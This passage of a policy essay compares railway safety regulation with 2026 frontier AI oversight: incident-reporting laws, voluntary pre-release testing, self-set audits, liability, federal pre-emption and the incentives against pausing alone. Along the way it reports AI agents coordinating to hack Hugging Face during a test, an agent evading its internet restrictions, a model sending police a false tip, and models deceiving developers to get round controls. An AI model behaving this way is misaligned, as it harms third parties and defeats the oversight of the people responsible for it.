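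A biological attack would be worse in this respect. If a model helped someone make a contagious pathogen, the first successful attack might be a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, more than twenty times as many as the delay over couplers and brakes can have caused. But there is a 90 per cent chance that ten years would pass without a death, so a government that waited for proof of harm would probably see none for a decade.

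Those numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year, and strict rules could easily do more harm than good. The calculation still shows that an absence of deaths is poor evidence of safety when the danger is rare and very large. An absence of deaths was much better evidence on the railways, because a dangerous practice on a busy line killed somebody fairly soon.

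AI accidents may also be less independent of one another than railway accidents. Suppose 1,000 train drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a signal on any given day. On average, one of them makes a mistake each day, and nearly all of them drive safely. If 1,000 copies of one AI model drive the trains instead, a situation that affects every line one day in 1,000 could make every copy misread a signal. The average would still be one mistake a day, but all 1,000 mistakes would happen on the same day.

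Real copies of a model wouldn't be quite so uniform, because they can respond differently to the same input. But unlike careless train drivers, the hundreds of agents in the July attack coordinated with each other. Three competing companies, Anthropic, Meta and Google, also had similar accidents partly because the same outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which their models broke into other organisations.

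Many of the people at risk may never have used the AI that harms them. Railways also killed bystanders, but people could largely avoid the danger by keeping off the track. Hugging Face's customers could not have known about OpenAI's test or avoided it. Customers can stop paying for a dangerous chatbot, but that doesn't help victims who weren't customers.

Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* concludes that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on how companies develop AI, because restrictions on data centres may not be enough. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop what the groups consider an unlawful path to disaster, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. These groups sued to prevent harm, whereas American trainmen could usually sue only after they were hurt, and often lost even then.

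### Rules that miss their target

The standard argument against regulating early is that lawmakers who act before they understand a danger will regulate the wrong thing. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had in mind engines that weighed up to 14 tons, but the speed limits also applied to light motor cars until Parliament relaxed them in 1896.

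AI rules can go out of date much faster than railway rules. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but computing was getting cheaper so quickly that equally capable models would soon have cost less.

The Brookings Institution's undated *History's message about regulating AI* suggests that governments should regulate the effects of a technology rather than the technology itself. It argues that governments did this with the railways, regulating rates and worker safety but not tracks and switches. This is wrong about safety, because governments protected people by regulating the equipment that was killing them. The British Act of 1889 made companies interlock their points and signals, and the Safety Appliance Act made American companies change their couplers and brakes.

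Vague rules are another risk. The steamboat law of 1838 required boiler inspections but never defined a safe boiler, and Congress had to add specific tests in 1852. Frazier mistakenly blames the law's failure on its targeting engineers instead of boilers.

The coupler rule avoided both problems, because anyone could check whether men still had to go between the cars, and companies could choose the design. A rule that agents in hacking tests must have no route to the internet would be similar, because an inspector could check it for any model. But no equally simple test shows whether a model will stay within its instructions in a new situation, or whether it would give real help to someone making a weapon. A law on those dangers would have to rely on broad wording, or on something easier to measure that might matter less.

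Governments can act early without choosing the equipment, however. In 1840 Britain required railways to report accidents, almost half a century before it required all of them to fit proper brakes. Frazier himself wants governments to start by learning to identify risks precisely, and he counts compulsory reporting among the features of good regulation. So his argument is much stronger against detailed early rules on how to build a model than against early inspection and reporting.

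### Twenty-seven years or eleven weeks

In the United States, the law requiring automatic couplers took full effect 27 years after Janney patented his design. Britain made brakes and signals compulsory 49 years after it appointed its first railway inspectors. What people learned in that time stayed useful, because link-and-pin couplers crushed hands the same way in 1893 as in 1873. The Brookings Institution points out that older inventions generally spread slowly enough for governments to catch up. The spindle, for example, took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe.

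The models in the July attack included GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that OpenAI hadn't yet released, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Eleven weeks after the attack ended, OpenAI was postponing the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' safety concerns. The median delay before the public hears about an agent's accident is ten weeks, and by then the developer may already be preparing a different model. If a new generation appeared every six months, the 27 years America spent on couplers would cover 54 generations.

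AI companies can also fix their systems faster than the railroads could. The railroads took seven years after the Safety Appliance Act to finish re-equipping their freight cars. A developer that runs its model in data centres can change it for every customer within a day, although it can't recall an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Better isolation for tests should also protect people from later models, since it doesn't depend on how any particular model behaves. Findings about a model's behaviour are more likely to go out of date, so researchers may have to repeat much of that work for each new model.

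## 2023–2026: AI oversight compared with the steps taken on railways

American states have begun to make AI companies report accidents, which is where Britain started with railways in 1840. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI, though Congress has not.

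| Step | On the railways | For frontier AI in the United States, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accident reports | Compulsory in Britain from 1840 | Compulsory in California, and in New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| Independent investigation | British inspectors from 1840 | No agency has this job |
| Inspection before opening | British inspectors could have an opening postponed from 1842 | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
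| Compulsory devices | Britain 1889, United States 1893 | None, but Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
| Liability | Congress strengthened workers' claims in 1908 | Ordinary lawsuits; the new state laws give victims no extra right to sue |
| Federal law in place of state laws | Interstate rates from 1887, couplers and brakes from 1893 | None, despite several attempts |

### What counts as an accident

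California gives large developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

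Illinois also allows 72 hours to report an incident, but its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines an incident narrowly. A developer has to report losing control of a model, or the theft of a model's weights, only if someone is killed or injured. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

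None of the AI accidents of 2026 is known to have injured anyone, so only the law's last category could apply to them. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face might qualify, but the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police almost certainly wouldn't.

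Britain's Act of 1840 also covered only accidents that injured someone, but an Act of 1871 added passenger-train collisions and derailments that hurt nobody. AI laws similarly need to cover near misses, because these may be the only warning before a catastrophe.

The public won't see the Illinois reports either, because the law exempts them from the state's freedom of information rules. Officials don't have to produce an anonymised summary until January 2029. Some secrecy is sensible, since a published report could show criminals a weakness before it is fixed, but the British inspectors' reports put pressure on railway companies because anyone could read them.

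### Who investigates

After the Armagh collision, a government inspector could summon witnesses and demand papers. No American agency has the same role for AI. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the July attack on Hugging Face the same day as OpenAI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Neither group had the legal power to make OpenAI hand over anything.

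In November 2026, members of the House of Representatives from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it plans to assess the causes of AI incidents by drawing on its members' contacts in industry and government. The caucus is an informal group and can't issue subpoenas, but congressional committees can, and Democrats, who won both houses in the November elections, have promised to do so. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may also bring out more records, though a company defending itself in court has good reason to disclose as little as possible.

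The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine models, have dangerous ones withdrawn from the European market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and one of the models in the July attack was unreleased.

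### Testing before release

In May 2026 the Trump administration considered requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain models. Previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about hacking, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the official review of new drugs, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

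The order Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

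The order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. If officials found a serious flaw on the twenty-ninth day, they could only ask the company to wait, whereas the Board of Trade could require a railway to do so.

In August large developers met officials at the White House to settle how the voluntary system would work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing the framework and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. Companies can hardly prepare for a review without seeing its rules. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaign groups asked the administration to release the framework so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

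A check just before release would also come too late to prevent some accidents. A new railway endangered no passengers until it opened, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Illinois will partly address this danger by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

### Audits of a company's own rules

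The Acts of 1889 and 1893 specified what railway equipment had to do, whereas Illinois requires AI companies to write their own rules. From January 2028, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it does. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that companies must show they comply with their own standards. This is closer to the British laws of the 1870s, which made railways disclose their signals and brakes, than to the 1889 Act, which made them install better ones.

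A developer can therefore pass its audit by promising less. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the Illinois law, Anthropic would have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would have checked its compliance with the weaker policy.

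There is still a reasonable case for starting this way. Nobody has yet found an AI safeguard as dependable as the automatic coupler, and comparing several companies' plans might show which safeguards work.

Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer they audit, and bars developers from tying the fee to the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can hire a different one next year, so the auditor has a reason not to be too strict. Major-General Hutchinson, who investigated the Armagh accident, didn't need the railway's business. A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state, which would at least make bad ones easier to identify.

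The fines are small relative to OpenAI's revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year in late November. Illinois's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or about ten minutes of that revenue, and the European maximum would be about $1.5 billion. The Safety Appliance Act's $100 fines were small too, but the act also let railroads refuse other companies' cars that lacked proper brakes. Large customers could put similar pressure on AI by refusing to buy from any developer that failed its audit.

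The federal government has no compulsory audits. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it created no new legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". Each company promised four layers of control:

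- technical controls during training and use, including controls to stop models hacking into systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest

Kumari, in *US AI accord*, reports that the accord doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the fair question of who will audit the auditors, though her own firm sells AI audits and she would gain from strict standards for them.

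The companies did agree to meet to set safety standards, but these will be voluntary, like the car builders' standard for couplers. According to the accord, as reported in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Who pays for the harm

Neither New York nor Illinois lets victims sue a developer for breaking the state's new AI law, and in Illinois only the attorney general can seek the fines. Both states leave existing rights to sue in place, so an injured person would have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence, which American trainmen found hard to use before 1908.

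The White House wants to limit developers' liability further. In March it asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when somebody else uses their product to break the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). If a $5 million safeguard would prevent $20 million of fraud by a model's users, but victims can sue only the fraudsters, who have probably disappeared or spent the money, the developer gains nothing by installing the safeguard. The fellow-servant rule had a similar effect, because it let injured workers sue only another employee, who could rarely pay.

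The proposal has some merit. Nobody expected a railroad to compensate the victims of a robber who travelled by train, and a developer liable for every crime committed with its model might refuse a lot of useful work. But a railroad couldn't tell what a passenger was planning, while an AI developer can often see what users ask its model to do. A fairer rule might hold developers liable only when they neglect reasonable precautions. The proposal also might not protect a developer whose own agents broke into another company, since no outsider would have misused them.

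As introduced in 2025, another California bill, SB 813, would have given developers some protection from injury lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified their models. This could encourage companies to seek certification, but they might then rely on the certificate and take less care. Captain Tyler had the same worry about compulsory railway equipment. Granting the protection would be worthwhile only if the certifiers were very good.

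Insurers can also enforce safety. Frazier notes that Louisiana once denied insurance claims to steamboats without an up-to-date inspection. An AI insurer could similarly require a good audit or charge developers more if they don't have one. But the Illinois law doesn't require developers to carry insurance, and a company that expects few successful lawsuits has little reason to buy much.

### Congress and the states

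Federal pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. The table below lists the attempts to use it against state AI laws. It draws mainly on two Broadband Breakfast articles, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | Position in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Ten-year freeze on state AI laws | The Senate had removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
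| December 2025 | Executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | No court ruling yet on whether state laws must give way |
| March 2026 | White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress hadn't enacted it |
| June 2026 | House draft with a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build models | Its authors had split it into separate bills |
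| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill to replace state rules on AI transparency, audits and incident reports | Its Democratic co-author was rewriting it to keep stricter state laws |

Federal pressure may have had some effect even without a court ruling. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over the original. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told Utah's Senate in February that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill, which then died there.

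The states are in a much stronger position than they were after *Wabash* in 1886, when they lost control of interstate railroad rates and Congress stepped in within months. They still have their AI laws, so Congress is under less pressure to act. A company might challenge Illinois's law by arguing that it regulates the whole country, because developers sell the same model everywhere. An AI law that treats local and outside companies alike would probably have a good chance of surviving that challenge. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how pigs must be raised if their meat is sold in the state, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

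State laws on frontier AI are fairly uniform, though AI companies complain of a patchwork, as the railroads did about state coupler laws. New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law, and the compromise brought the two states' laws closer together, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "essentially a national framework".

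The remaining differences are mostly manageable. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's usual 15-day deadline, whereas a railroad couldn't fit two kinds of coupler to the same end of a car. Other AI and internet laws can conflict more seriously. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they can keep (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

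Frazier warns against making state rules national too early, which could lock in mistakes, and against waiting so long that companies can exploit differences between states. The rewritten FRONTIER Act might avoid both problems by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further. Companies would have less certainty than under one national rule, but a freeze would stop states from responding to new dangers. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill, told the same panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

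A strong federal law still looks unlikely soon. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they would normally need to end debate on a bill, and far from the two-thirds of both houses needed to override a Trump veto. Illinois has prepared for a federal law anyway, and will let developers follow federal rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict on reporting and audits.

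### Pausing alone

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its instructions in internal tests. So a company that depends on investors can hold back a product, at least after embarrassing accidents. The delay may have contributed to OpenAI's slow revenue growth that autumn, as may its price cuts.

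Under its February policy, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate the speed of their work (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). These positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks pausing alone mostly helps its rivals. They also suited a company about to sell shares to the public, because investors would worry much less about a delay that applied to everyone.

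A railroad that wouldn't convert its cars to better couplers until others did had a similar excuse, but its situation was different. Converting alone did little for its trainmen's safety, though the railroad didn't lose freight to competitors with worse couplers. A developer that pauses training alone immediately prevents accidents in that training, but it can't prevent its competitors' accidents or stop their new models from attracting its customers.

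The incentive to cooperate is also weaker in AI. Suppose two developers could each avoid $2 billion in expected accident costs by delaying their next models to test them further. If both wait, each loses $1 billion in sales. If only one waits, it loses $4 billion in sales and the other gains $3 billion. The table shows the first developer's gain or loss compared with both releasing now.

| | Second developer waits | Second developer releases now |
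| --- | --- | --- |
| First developer waits | gains $1 billion | loses $2 billion |
| First developer releases now | gains $3 billion | no change |

The first developer does better by releasing now, whatever the second does. The same is true for the second, so both release, although both would have been better off waiting. The numbers are invented, but the same problem broke up the railroads' agreements on rates. Standardizing couplers was easier, because once most railroads had converted, the rest had good reason to follow.

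An agreement on pacing would therefore need somebody to enforce it. Amodei also proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic committed to do this unilaterally and OpenAI promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). If the evaluators could report to other developers, they might detect cheating better than the railroad pools did. But a private agreement to delay products could break antitrust law, as the railroads' rate agreements did in 1897. A government could avoid this problem by setting the rules itself or expressly permitting the agreement.

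### Who presses for safety

The trainmen who campaigned for couplers were also the people losing their hands, and they belonged to unions and could vote. AI has no comparable group. Employees of AI developers may see a danger first, but they aren't especially likely to be its victims, and many own shares that could lose value if a release is delayed.

Illinois legally protects some of these employees if they tell the state about a serious danger. It also requires large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously within the company. But these rules cover only people whose job includes assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of critical incidents. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

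Public opinion may matter more. In a survey early in 2026, 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Lau and colleagues report that in a November exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Many people dislike data centres for raising electricity prices, so the exit poll isn't necessarily a mandate for safety laws.

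Organised pressure for AI oversight comes from a wide range of groups. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, objected to the three-year freeze on state laws, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants compulsory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to stop the release of catastrophically risky models. Together these groups could be powerful, but they have different priorities, and none has a direct interest in one particular remedy, as the trainmen did.

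### Do the companies want to be regulated?

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois law while trade groups criticised it, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. The companies' support might fit Gabriel Kolko's argument that the railroads wanted federal regulation for their own benefit, because a law that checks companies against their own promises places little burden on them and could prevent a stricter one. Large technology companies have also lobbied Congress for a national standard that would override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

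But Illinois doesn't fit well with one common version of this argument, that big companies want rules to keep out small competitors. The audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up wouldn't have to pay for one. If the companies wanted to get rid of state laws, they also had little reason to support a new one, unless they hoped it would push Congress to act.

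OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the northern railroads that had already paid for new equipment and stood to gain from a law that required the others to buy it too. Both companies already publish safety policies and employ people to carry them out, so the Illinois law adds less to their costs than it does for a large rival that has done little of this work.

Kolko's argument fits the campaign for federal pre-emption better, particularly where companies want to remove state rules without accepting equally strict federal ones. A stronger test of OpenAI's and Anthropic's motives would be whether they support a law that lets the government stop them from releasing a model.
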